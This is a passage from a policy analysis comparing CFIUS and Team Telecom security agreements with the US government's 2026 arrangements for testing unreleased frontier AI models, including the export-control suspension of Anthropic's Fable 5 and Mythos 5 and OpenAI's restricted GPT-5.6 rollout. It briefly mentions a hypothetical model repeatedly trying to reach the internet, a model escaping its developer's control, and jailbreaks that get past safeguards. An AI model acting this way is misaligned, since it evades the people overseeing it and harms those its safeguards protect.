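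The Joint Commitment's outside auditor resembles the one in CFIUS agreements but reports to different people. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's monitoring software missed a model's repeated attempts to reach the internet. Under a CFIUS agreement, the auditor would tell the government, which could demand a correction and might impose a fine. Under the Joint Commitment, the auditor would tell a committee of the company's own board. Independent directors might well insist on a repair, but they also have to consider shareholders, who may lose money if a launch is late.

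Trump called the pledge "morally binding" and said that the companies "have to self-police." Duball reported that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The text acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the pledge to reporters as a start.

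At the signing, Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort, and said he would soon name someone to oversee it. On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. None of the four layers of the Joint Commitment gives officials the right to see the audit reports, so a government overseer would have to ask the companies for them or find some other legal power to demand them.

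Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have both signed the Joint Commitment and made testing agreements with CAISI. Meta and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment but are not among the five developers whose testing agreements NIST announced. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the Joint Commitment. In CFIUS and Team Telecom cases, the law determines which companies have to deal with the government, while AI developers can largely choose which promises to make.

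### The terms side by side

The table compares the usual terms of CFIUS and Team Telecom security agreements with what is publicly known about government access to unreleased AI models. "Not public" means the term may exist in a document the government has not released.

| Term | CFIUS agreement | Team Telecom agreement | AI access as publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A foreign investment that creates a security risk other laws don't adequately address | A license application, or a review of an existing license, that raises a security concern about a carrier | The developer's decision to offer a model; the August framework covers only closed frontier models |
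| What the company gets | Clearance of the deal and a safe harbor | A recommendation that the FCC grant or keep the license on conditions | Test results, advice and official goodwill; no known safe harbor |
| Who signs | The American business, often its investors, and federal agencies | The carrier, and in longer contracts the departments too | The developer and CAISI for testing agreements; Trump and company executives for the Joint Commitment; not public for the framework |
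| Access and inspection | Usually a right to enter, inspect records and interview staff | Access to records and equipment lists; site visits under many agreements | Access to the model, often with reduced safeguards; any right to inspect the company is not public |
| Duty to report | Often annual reports, plus known or suspected violations | Often regular reports and updated equipment lists | Not public for testing agreements or the framework; internal reports to the board under the Joint Commitment |
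| Notice of later changes | Often required, sometimes with a government right to object | Required before changes to owners, key equipment or contractors | Not public; CAISI can assess models again after release |
| Outside auditor | Required in some agreements; officials can reject the firm | Required in some agreements | Not public for testing agreements or the framework; required by the Joint Commitment, reporting to the board |
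| Penalty | A fine, a new review or, in the end, an order to sell | An FCC fine or loss of the license | Not public for testing agreements or the framework; none announced for the Joint Commitment |
| End date | Varies; many last for years | Usually lasts as long as the license | Not public; the framework's review lasts up to 30 days |
| Publication | Mostly confidential | Many letters are public in FCC records | The Joint Commitment is public; NIST has announced the testing agreements; the framework is unpublished |

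The last column combines arrangements with different purposes, which makes access to AI models look more complete than it is. It includes an outside auditor, for example, but CAISI's testers have no known right to read the auditor's report.

### American companies and dangerous products

CFIUS and Team Telecom worry mainly about who owns a company, so many of their terms separate the business from its foreign owner.

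These terms would do little about the dangers that CAISI tests for. A model that helps people attack hospital networks is dangerous even if all its developer's shareholders and engineers are American. The relevant precedents are the terms that deal with the product, such as the source code reviews in CFIUS's risk matrix, and the terms that restrict access to sensitive information, which officials could use to protect an unreleased model from theft.

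Ownership reviews also give officials an obvious time to act, because a buyer wants to close its deal and a carrier needs its license before it can start service. An AI developer produces many versions of a model, uses some of them internally and decides for itself when one is ready to sell, so officials have to choose when to ask for access. If they ask early, the model may change before release, and if they ask late, it may already have caused harm inside the company.

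### Learning about a model and controlling it

The testing agreements mainly give officials information about a model. The executive order adds the aim of giving government and private defenders a head start in using the model to repair their systems. Officials can achieve both aims without telling the developer what to do.

The terms that are public commit the developer to giving testers access, but not to acting on what they find. Suppose that on the twentieth day of a review, testers discover a simple trick that defeats the model's safeguards and gets it to plan an attack on a hospital's network. Once they report this, the developer can postpone the launch, repair the safeguards or release the model unchanged without breaking those terms.

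In the Ohio case, by contrast, an inspector who finds that an administrator abroad has opened patients' records has found a breach of the agreement, so officials can move straight to a remediation plan or a fine. For AI testing to work the same way, the developer would have to agree beforehand on what it will do if a model reaches a certain level of danger. The unpublished agreements may contain such terms, but NIST's description of product improvements as voluntary suggests that they don't.

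Testers may still have considerable influence. A developer that ignored a specific written warning would look reckless if someone later used the model in an attack, and customers or courts might hold the warning against it. The developer also has its own reasons to avoid selling a product that helps criminals. These pressures are weakest when a rival is about to release something better, because that is when a delay hurts the developer most.

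### The missing statute

Section 721 gives CFIUS duties as well as powers, and no comparable law applies to the AI arrangements. No rule would stop CAISI from signing an agreement that gave it no way to verify the company's promises.

Team Telecom is a closer comparison because it also operates under an executive order. That order, Executive Order 13913 of 2020, and Executive Order 14409 both assign work to a group of agencies and set time limits. But the 2020 order added a procedure to a licensing system that Congress had created decades before, so officials can recommend that the FCC deny a license if a carrier refuses to answer Team Telecom's questions. Officials acting under Executive Order 14409 have no one to send such a recommendation to when a developer refuses to submit a model.

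A developer that cooperates gets less certainty than a foreign buyer, because the AI arrangements have no known equivalent of the CFIUS safe harbor. Anthropic's 2024 testing agreement with the government did not stop the administration from acting against its models in June 2026. A company that submits a model gains mostly goodwill. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces."

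Goodwill can be valuable to a company that sells to federal agencies or needs their help with permits and exports. But a company can't easily rely on it, because officials can withdraw it without giving reasons and the next administration may not honor it. The order creates no rights that a developer could enforce against the government in court.

### When a model changes after testing

AI models can change faster than most of the businesses that CFIUS monitors. After releasing a model, a developer may train it further, loosen its safeguards because customers complain about refusals, or connect it to new tools.

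Test results can become a poor guide to a model's risk if the developer later lets the model do more. For example, officials might test a model that can only answer questions, and six months later the developer might let it control a computer and work on a task for days without supervision. The model's underlying knowledge would be the same, but someone could now use it to carry out an attack, not just to get advice about one.

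CAISI's agreements allow for assessments after release, so its staff could test a model again if they knew it had changed. A Team Telecom carrier must tell officials before it replaces important equipment, but no published term requires an AI developer to give notice before it adds a major capability. Developers' public announcements cover new products fairly well, but CAISI's staff would be less likely to learn about a change to a model that the developer uses only internally.

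## Three views of negotiated access: sufficient, in need of a statute, or an unaccountable control

Under the published AI agreements, the developer decides whether to offer a model for testing and what to do if testers find something alarming. Some people think this is enough, because developers have sound reasons to cooperate. Others want Congress to make the arrangement law. Critics of the Trump administration argue that testing is not voluntary in practice, and that officials already decide which models the public can use. Many of these critics also want a statute, mainly to restrain the government.

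### Comparisons with CFIUS and other agencies

Few writers on AI testing mention CFIUS, and the best-known proposals of 2026 use other agencies as models. In the most direct treatment, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock and colleagues (2024) ranked the laws that officials might already use to oversee AI. They placed CFIUS review among the "somewhat less promising" ones, along with the Atomic Energy Act and copyright law. They considered export controls more promising, and the administration turned to them two years later.

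Bullock and colleagues assessed CFIUS as a tool that officials could use on AI developers directly. CFIUS would be of little use against an American developer with no foreign investor. Writers on AI have mostly not addressed the separate question of whether its way of negotiating and monitoring agreements would suit such a developer.

They have looked to other agencies instead. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic has proposed testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft before airlines can fly them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on something like FINRA, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. *A Safety and Security Framework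 for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, borrows from federal oversight of nuclear plants and large banks.

These bodies all apply common rules to a whole industry. CAISI deals with AI developers more the way CFIUS deals with foreign buyers, negotiating with one company at a time and keeping most of the terms confidential. CFIUS is therefore a better guide to how the present arrangements might work than to what most reformers want.

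### The case for voluntary testing

The administration presents voluntary testing as a way to learn about models' dangerous abilities without slowing developers down. The June executive order aims to avoid "overly burdensome regulation," according to CIO Dive. In a May statement carried by Axios, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI."

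Ball and Frazier (2026) made a more detailed argument in *Kicking the Tires*. Dean Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Kevin Frazier directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas. They worry that developers learn what a new model can do weeks or months before the people who have to defend against it. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos could, with some reliability, run a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. If Anthropic had simply put the model on sale, a county government would have had little time to prepare.

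Ball and Frazier propose that developers give CAISI any model with "materially new capabilities" two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI's tests showed that a new model could break into the systems that county election offices use, CAISI would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. If CISA's director judged that a serious incident was likely to occur imminently, the director could use an existing emergency fund to pay specialists to look for weaknesses in the counties' systems and help fix them. The developer would then release the model.

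This plan deals with a gap in the published agreements, which don't commit anyone to act on an alarming result. The developer doesn't have to change anything, because the government responds by protecting the likely victims. That could work fairly well for hacking, since defenders can repair software. Three weeks is short, though, for a county with no security staff. The plan would work much less well for biology. If testers found that a model could help someone design a dangerous virus, the government couldn't prepare the population in three weeks, and changing or delaying the model might be the only practical protection.

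The plan also depends on developers agreeing to take part. Ball and Frazier think they would, partly to avoid blame. In their example, a developer releases a powerful hacking model days before an election, and the losing side then says criminals used it to tamper with the results. A developer that had gone through government testing would be much better able to answer the charge.

Ball and Frazier doubt that the President could force developers to take part. They consider three laws that might allow it, mainly the Defense Production Act. Title VII of that act, which they call a "potpourri" of provisions, lets officials gather information from companies, but Ball and Frazier don't think it lets officials make a company hand over a model. Section 721, which they don't discuss, is in the same title. In that section, Congress gave the government strong power over private deals, but in explicit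 terms and only for foreign investment.

Ball and Frazier also tell developers that a voluntary system is their best chance to "keep a mandatory one off the table." This is probably good advice, but it implies that developers would have one less reason to cooperate if they became confident that Congress would never make testing mandatory.

Voluntary agreements also have practical advantages. They can change quickly. CAISI added three developers in a single announcement in May 2026, while lawmakers were still considering draft bills in October. They also make it easier to use the developer's knowledge, because an engineer who helped train a model can show testers which tools and instructions bring out its best performance. A law could compel a company to hand over the model, but it would have more trouble compelling this kind of help.

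Other supporters of voluntary testing mainly fear mandatory government approval. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, accepts that worries about hacking are legitimate but calls mandatory approval the wrong response. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that a government that can hold up a release will eventually use that power for other purposes. In 2022 China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023 it extended registration and security assessments to public AI services, and regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics. Loesel worries that an American agency might likewise move from checking a model's safeguards against hacking to questioning its disagreements with federal policy.

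Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, recommends that the government keep using CAISI's voluntary tests. American courts would resist such political demands more than Chinese courts do, so the comparison with China is limited. A bigger problem with the recommendation is that officials may not need a licensing law to get this kind of leverage. A month after Loesel wrote, the administration used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

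Some supporters would leave even more to the companies. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the September pledge "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation and adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Unlike the promise Ball and Frazier want, the pledge gives government testers no access to models.

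### The case for a statute

Sexton's *Check Before Launch* says that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and argues that it should do the same for the most powerful AI models. The comparison with cars is inexact, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. But the car example does show that a law can set binding rules without making companies wait for government approval.

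Sexton, writing for the think tank Third Way, describes the current system as ad hoc, with the White House making the final decisions through executive orders and export controls. People who want a statute therefore hope to replace both the developers' discretion and the government's. They have to decide which companies the law would cover, what testers would look for, what would happen after a bad result and who could challenge a decision.

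In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a law that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic (Quartz, 2026). It would apply only if the developer also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A company could tell whether the law covered it, which is hard in the current system because the threshold is classified. But a fixed number becomes outdated as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, so Congress would probably have to let an agency revise it.

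*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a common scale of hazard levels for the tests. NIST, the national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would write it within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own required safeguards, much as laboratories must follow stricter rules when they handle deadlier microbes. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check that the companies followed the safeguards. The proposal notes that the Pentagon already places its own staff inside weapons factories to watch the work.

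A draft in the House of Representatives relies more on private firms. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that large developers would have to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risk. CAISI's director would license and oversee outside organizations that verify developers' work. Developers could not retaliate against whistleblowers and would have to report critical safety incidents to the director. CFIUS agreements often contain a similar duty to report.

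Rasser has the most developed answer on what should happen after a bad result. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants Congress to create an independent agency with CAISI as its technical core. It would review models for 30 days before release and issue written findings. Its response would depend on what it found:

- If testers found a narrow trick for getting around a model's safeguards, the developer might have to fix it and monitor for further attempts.
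- If the model gave moderate help to people who wanted to misuse it, the developer could release it with narrower access and more detailed logs.
- If the model had a high-risk ability and users could bypass the safeguards, the agency could restrict access temporarily until the developer made repairs.
- If there was an acute threat to national security, the agency could issue an emergency order and hold a classified review.

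In an emergency the agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim, and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to give the developer a full written decision within 30 days. Rasser argues that 72 hours is realistic because the agency would already have its own results from testing the model before release, and would only need to find out whether the new claim was true.

These graded responses resemble mitigation under CFIUS, although Rasser doesn't draw the comparison. Rasser also distinguishes between creating a competent evaluator and giving someone the authority to act on its findings. Team Telecom and the FCC divide the work this way, but CAISI has no partner with that authority.

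Rasser would put the burden of proof on the government in appeals. An order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline, and a developer could sue the agency. This would give American developers more protection than foreign buyers get under Section 721, which exempts the President's decisions on their deals from judicial review.

Opponents worry that a required review would slow American companies down. Rasser replies that the 30 days would mostly overlap with testing that developers do anyway, and that a scheduled delay is less disruptive than a sudden shutdown. But if officials want a model close to its final form, as they reportedly do under the August framework, some of the review will fall after the developer has finished its own tests. The second point is stronger, because a company can plan around a delay it knows about in advance.

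Another objection is that the agency's officials could come to serve the companies they oversee, or that a president could use the agency for political ends. Rasser thinks the current system is more vulnerable to both. The June shutdown began when Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about a weakness that Amazon's researchers had reportedly found in a competitor's models. To protect the new agency, Rasser suggests fixed, staggered terms for its leaders, published findings, several competing evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. These measures would help, but a determined administration could still pressure the staff.

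Some companies would accept required testing without required approval. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that he would rather see money for testing infrastructure than a formal approval regime, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI has since called for the government to set the rules, and its *A blueprint for a federal framework* states that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes and not be left to any one lab. The Institute for Security and Technology found the blueprint much more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure models, define thresholds or set up the bodies that would assess them. If Congress passed a law like the blueprint, states would lose some of their powers at once, while the federal tests might take years to build.

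### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

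Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers and their models from time to time. Developers could pay the evaluators, as companies pay CFIUS monitors, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found a listed, imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department. A federal judge would then decide whether to stop the model, according to the cybersecurity newsletter *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

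This standard might be hard to meet before a release. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can plan a devastating attack on a hospital network and that its safeguards are easy to defeat. The government would have to convince a judge that the harm was imminent, and the developer could reply that no attacker had yet appeared. Under Section 721, the President needs only credible evidence that a foreign buyer might harm national security. Congress could reasonably require stronger evidence before the government stops an American company from selling its own product, but the draft requires much more.

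The draft is also narrower than Anthropic's June proposal, which would have let the government block or delay models that posed catastrophic risks, including the risk of AI speeding up AI development. Politico's account of the October draft doesn't list that risk among the grounds for blocking a model. An Anthropic spokesperson nevertheless told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals" in the company's June framework.

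Supporters of AI regulation attacked the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Hashim argued that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and that passing it could prevent stronger rules later. The first concern is plausible, because in June the Commerce Department stopped two models with a letter, without having to go to a judge first. But whether that was legal is disputed, so it's hard to say how much power the government would be giving up.

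After the draft leaked, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said on social media that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill. Cimino added that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because some of its ideas were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found this explanation inadequate and objected to circulating the draft at all. Companies usually ask Congress for more than they expect to get, so Mowshowitz took a weak opening request as a sign that Anthropic would settle for very little.

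The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had said that any such override should be "surgical." *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would rewrite part of the bill after the criticism.

The dispute shows that supporters of a statute can disagree about almost everything in it. The Institute for Law & AI took a similar position on the Great American AI Act. It called the bill the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but advised Congress not to pass it as written. It wanted stronger federal powers and a narrower override of state laws.

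### The case that voluntary testing is already licensing

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that release now depends on government consent. He concedes that no single step created a license requirement. But two weeks after the administration acted against Anthropic in June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news." In July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

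OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree, and two companies' experience in one summer doesn't prove that every developer needs permission. But if developers believe that refusing a request will leave them worse off than accepting it, that is enough to create a de facto license, even without a rule that applies to everyone. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raised the same doubt in *License to Model* (2026), noting that Anthropic had given the government an early look at its model and worked with officials on the risks before the export controls arrived.

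Secrecy makes it harder to tell what officials are asking for. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies that take part in the framework will see its details. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what outsiders still don't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which would matter to a British or Japanese testing office.

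Conner worries most about favoritism. No published rule limits whom officials can choose as "trusted partners" for early access. Conner imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but outsiders might be unable to find out if they did.

Conner doesn't oppose government power over dangerous models, and accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Conner proposes a law that would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. This is close to Rasser's plan. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* also accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle, but warns that White House discretion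 could "harden into the permanent structure" of AI governance.

The newsletter Transformer went further, describing licensing as possibly necessary. Its article *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the administration for creating the worst version of licensing, in which officials act after a release and without agreed thresholds. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, focuses more on who takes part in the decision. It argues that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics and into national security, where fewer people have a say.

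Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* is more skeptical of new laws. In the June executive order, the White House promises to work "hand-in-hand with American industry," and the article treats this closeness as the danger. It argues that the White House and the leading developers can both gain from controlling access to new models. Officials can reward their allies. The developers help write the framework and choose the trusted partners, which gives them the government's endorsement and a position that smaller rivals will struggle to match.

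The order doesn't limit how long trusted partners can have exclusive access to a model, or require the developer ever to release it to everyone. Just Security therefore argues that the arrangement could let officials and a few companies control part of the market indefinitely. This is less likely for most products, because developers have strong commercial reasons to sell widely. It is more plausible for a model that is unusually good at hacking, because the developer might prefer a few large customers to the risk of public misuse.

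Just Security warns that making the process mandatory "would only further lock in these dynamics," but it proposes no statute of its own. The warning applies most directly to a law that made the current framework compulsory and kept its secrecy and loose definitions. It applies less to Rasser's agency, which would have to publish its findings and defend them in court, although large companies could still pay for lawyers and compliance staff more easily than small ones.

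### Where the three views part

The disagreements come down to five matters: bargaining power, monitoring, penalties, verification and accountability.

Ball and Frazier think that reputation and the prospect of regulation give developers enough reason to cooperate. Rasser thinks the government needs a clear legal power to restrict a model, because without one it will use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Conner thinks officials already have plenty of bargaining power and that the problem is how few limits it has.

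The proposals differ on monitoring after the parties have agreed. Ball and Frazier's testing period ends when the model goes on sale, and the Joint Commitment leaves later checks to the companies and their auditors. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would keep examiners inside the companies. Either approach needs people with the time and skill to do the checks.

Supporters of voluntary testing rely on embarrassment and lost business to punish a developer that ignores a warning. Rasser wants penalties that are published in advance and increase with the danger. Conner complains that penalties already exist, but officials choose them case by case and companies can't tell in advance what will trigger them.

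Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that governments can constrain AI development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's results on "institutional faith." If testers can't reliably tell a safe model from a dangerous one, a government with the legal power to block releases will block some harmless models and let some harmful ones through.

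In a voluntary system, developers answer mainly to their customers and the public. A statute like Rasser's would also make the government answer to the courts and Congress. Just Security doubts that new rules would achieve much as long as the officials who apply them and the companies they oversee both benefit from keeping decisions private.

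## What each side can withhold: bargaining power with and without a legal veto

A company that signs a security agreement accepts years of restrictions and inspections, usually because it wants something the government can refuse. Foreign buyers want to own a business without fear of losing it later, and carriers want a license. An AI developer can release a model without government approval, so officials who want access to the model have had to find something else to withhold.

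### Why foreign buyers go to CFIUS

Most buyers could legally close their deals without telling CFIUS. According to CFIUS, 51 of the 140 declarations in 2025 fell under the mandatory filing rules, and companies filed the other 89 by choice.

Companies have reason to file partly because CFIUS can open a case itself. If a member agency believes a deal falls under Section 721 and may raise a security concern, the Committee can review it before or after it closes. Officials look for unfiled deals in public tips, news reports, commercial databases and classified reporting. In 2025 they identified thousands of possible unfiled deals and investigated 90. The Treasury then opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. In two other cases, companies filed after officials contacted them but before any formal request.

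Nine requests out of thousands of deals is a low rate, and the buyer of a business that isn't sensitive can probably ignore the risk. The buyer of a sensitive business could lose much more, because the President could order a sale years after closing, when the buyer has already merged the two companies' staff and systems. Bidders would know that the owner had to sell and would offer less.

Filing removes most of this risk through the safe harbor. CFIUS gives three examples of what can end that protection: a material misstatement in the filing, a later material misstatement to a monitoring agency, and a material violation of a mitigation agreement. A change of administration is not among them. The safe harbor also gives the company a reason to keep its promises after signing, because a material violation would put the purchase back at risk.

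CFIUS also has a strong position during the talks. A company needs the Committee's approval to withdraw a notice, and officials can attach conditions to that approval, as they did for five abandoned deals in 2025. Of that year's 61 withdrawals, 58 came after an investigation had begun. Companies refiled all but ten, so most evidently preferred to keep negotiating rather than give up. They abandoned seven of those ten deals over mitigation and three for commercial reasons.

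The President prohibited only two deals that year, but the power to prohibit affects many more. A company that expects to lose has good reason to withdraw first, since the President must announce a prohibition publicly. We can't tell from the figures how many companies signed security agreements because they feared a prohibition and how many because they wanted the safe harbor, because clearance both removes the threat and provides the safe harbor.

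The Treasury has also begun to offer faster reviews as a reward. In a pilot program it launched in 2025, investors can give CFIUS detailed information about themselves before they have a deal to file. The program is meant to speed up reviews for investors from allied countries.

### Who gains from delay in telecom cases

Team Telecom can only advise the FCC, and before 2020 it had no deadline for doing so. In 2011 the American subsidiary of China Mobile, a Chinese state-owned carrier, applied for a Section 214 authorization. Officials took seven years to recommend that the FCC deny the application, and the FCC denied it in 2019.

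The delay was an embarrassing administrative failure, but the government lost little bargaining power because of it. China Mobile couldn't offer the service without a license, so each year without a decision had the same effect as a refusal.

China Unicom, another state-owned carrier, was in the opposite position because its American subsidiary had held Section 214 authority since 2002 and had never signed a security agreement. Team Telecom therefore had no agreed right to inspect the company or its records and could not see how it operated. China Unicom could keep operating while officials decided what to do. To get an agreement at that stage, they would have needed the FCC to threaten the license. The FCC revoked the license in 2022.

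Much as China Unicom could, an AI developer can carry on until somebody stops it, even if officials haven't finished their tests when the June executive order's 30 days run out. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that nobody knows what would happen then, or what would happen if the two sides still disagreed about how to fix a problem. It adds that developers know they could face legal and financial backlash if they went ahead. Anthropic's experience in June 2026 gave them some idea of what that backlash might involve.

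### Anthropic withdraws two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners to use in defending software against attack.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

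The Commerce Department based the order on its power over exports, which lets it require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Giving a foreign national access to that technology inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export." The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The testing process in the June 2 executive order was not used because officials had not yet designed it.

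Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The administration said it feared that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence agencies could misuse such models. Transformer noted that an official also told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down for a few weeks, until the government strengthened its own defenses.

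These concerns are different because Anthropic could fix a jailbreak by improving the safeguards, but no change to the model would have made the government's own systems safer. If officials mainly wanted time, the jailbreak may have given them an opportunity to act more than a reason to.

Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. It said the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. The company argued that if the government applied the same standard to every frontier developer, none of them could release anything new.

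Anthropic then tested other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case from the Amazon report, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others could check it fairly easily because the rival models were already available.

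On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day. Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the terms, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained in a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

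This was effectively mitigation, since the government dropped its objection in return for promises about future conduct. Anthropic also announced that it would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside government testers, and supply computing power for the tests. Officials gained a lot in 18 days, but the export controls were not the only reason, since some of these promises built on nearly two years of earlier cooperation.

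Lutnick's public announcement also shows that the June 12 letter had imposed a license requirement on exports of the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as writing that "a license is no longer required." Ten days after President Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement for AI models, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose one on two of them.

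### OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing the government its upcoming model, GPT-5.6, for about a month when its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it with Lutnick on June 24. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the government's request to limit the release the next day, and on June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies.

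Accounts differ on how much control the government had over that list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had to approve each customer. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) also reported that customers needed clearance, though OpenAI described the process to the reporters as sharing names and getting feedback.

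OpenAI was under no order to do this and presented its decision as voluntary. Officials worried about GPT-5.6's hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the most powerful version found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself.

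OpenAI complied because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. But it objected that such a process kept good tools from people who defend computer systems, and said the process should not become the long-term default. CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

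A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. A White House official disputed this in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and that any testing is voluntary.

The official was right that no rule required OpenAI to get permission. But OpenAI had expected at most a staggered release, and it still accepted a limit of about 20 customers, each of whom the government had to approve. Companies don't often accept terms they dislike from someone whose consent they don't need, which suggests that OpenAI needed the government's consent in practice.

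Even some supporters of voluntary testing saw this as a form of licensing. Dean Ball said the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime," Roytburg and Nolan reported.

### The pressure on Meta

Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in late June the White House called on Meta, which had no announced testing agreement, to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others were doing. The appeal came 12 days after the order against Anthropic, so Meta could see that officials were prepared to do more than ask.

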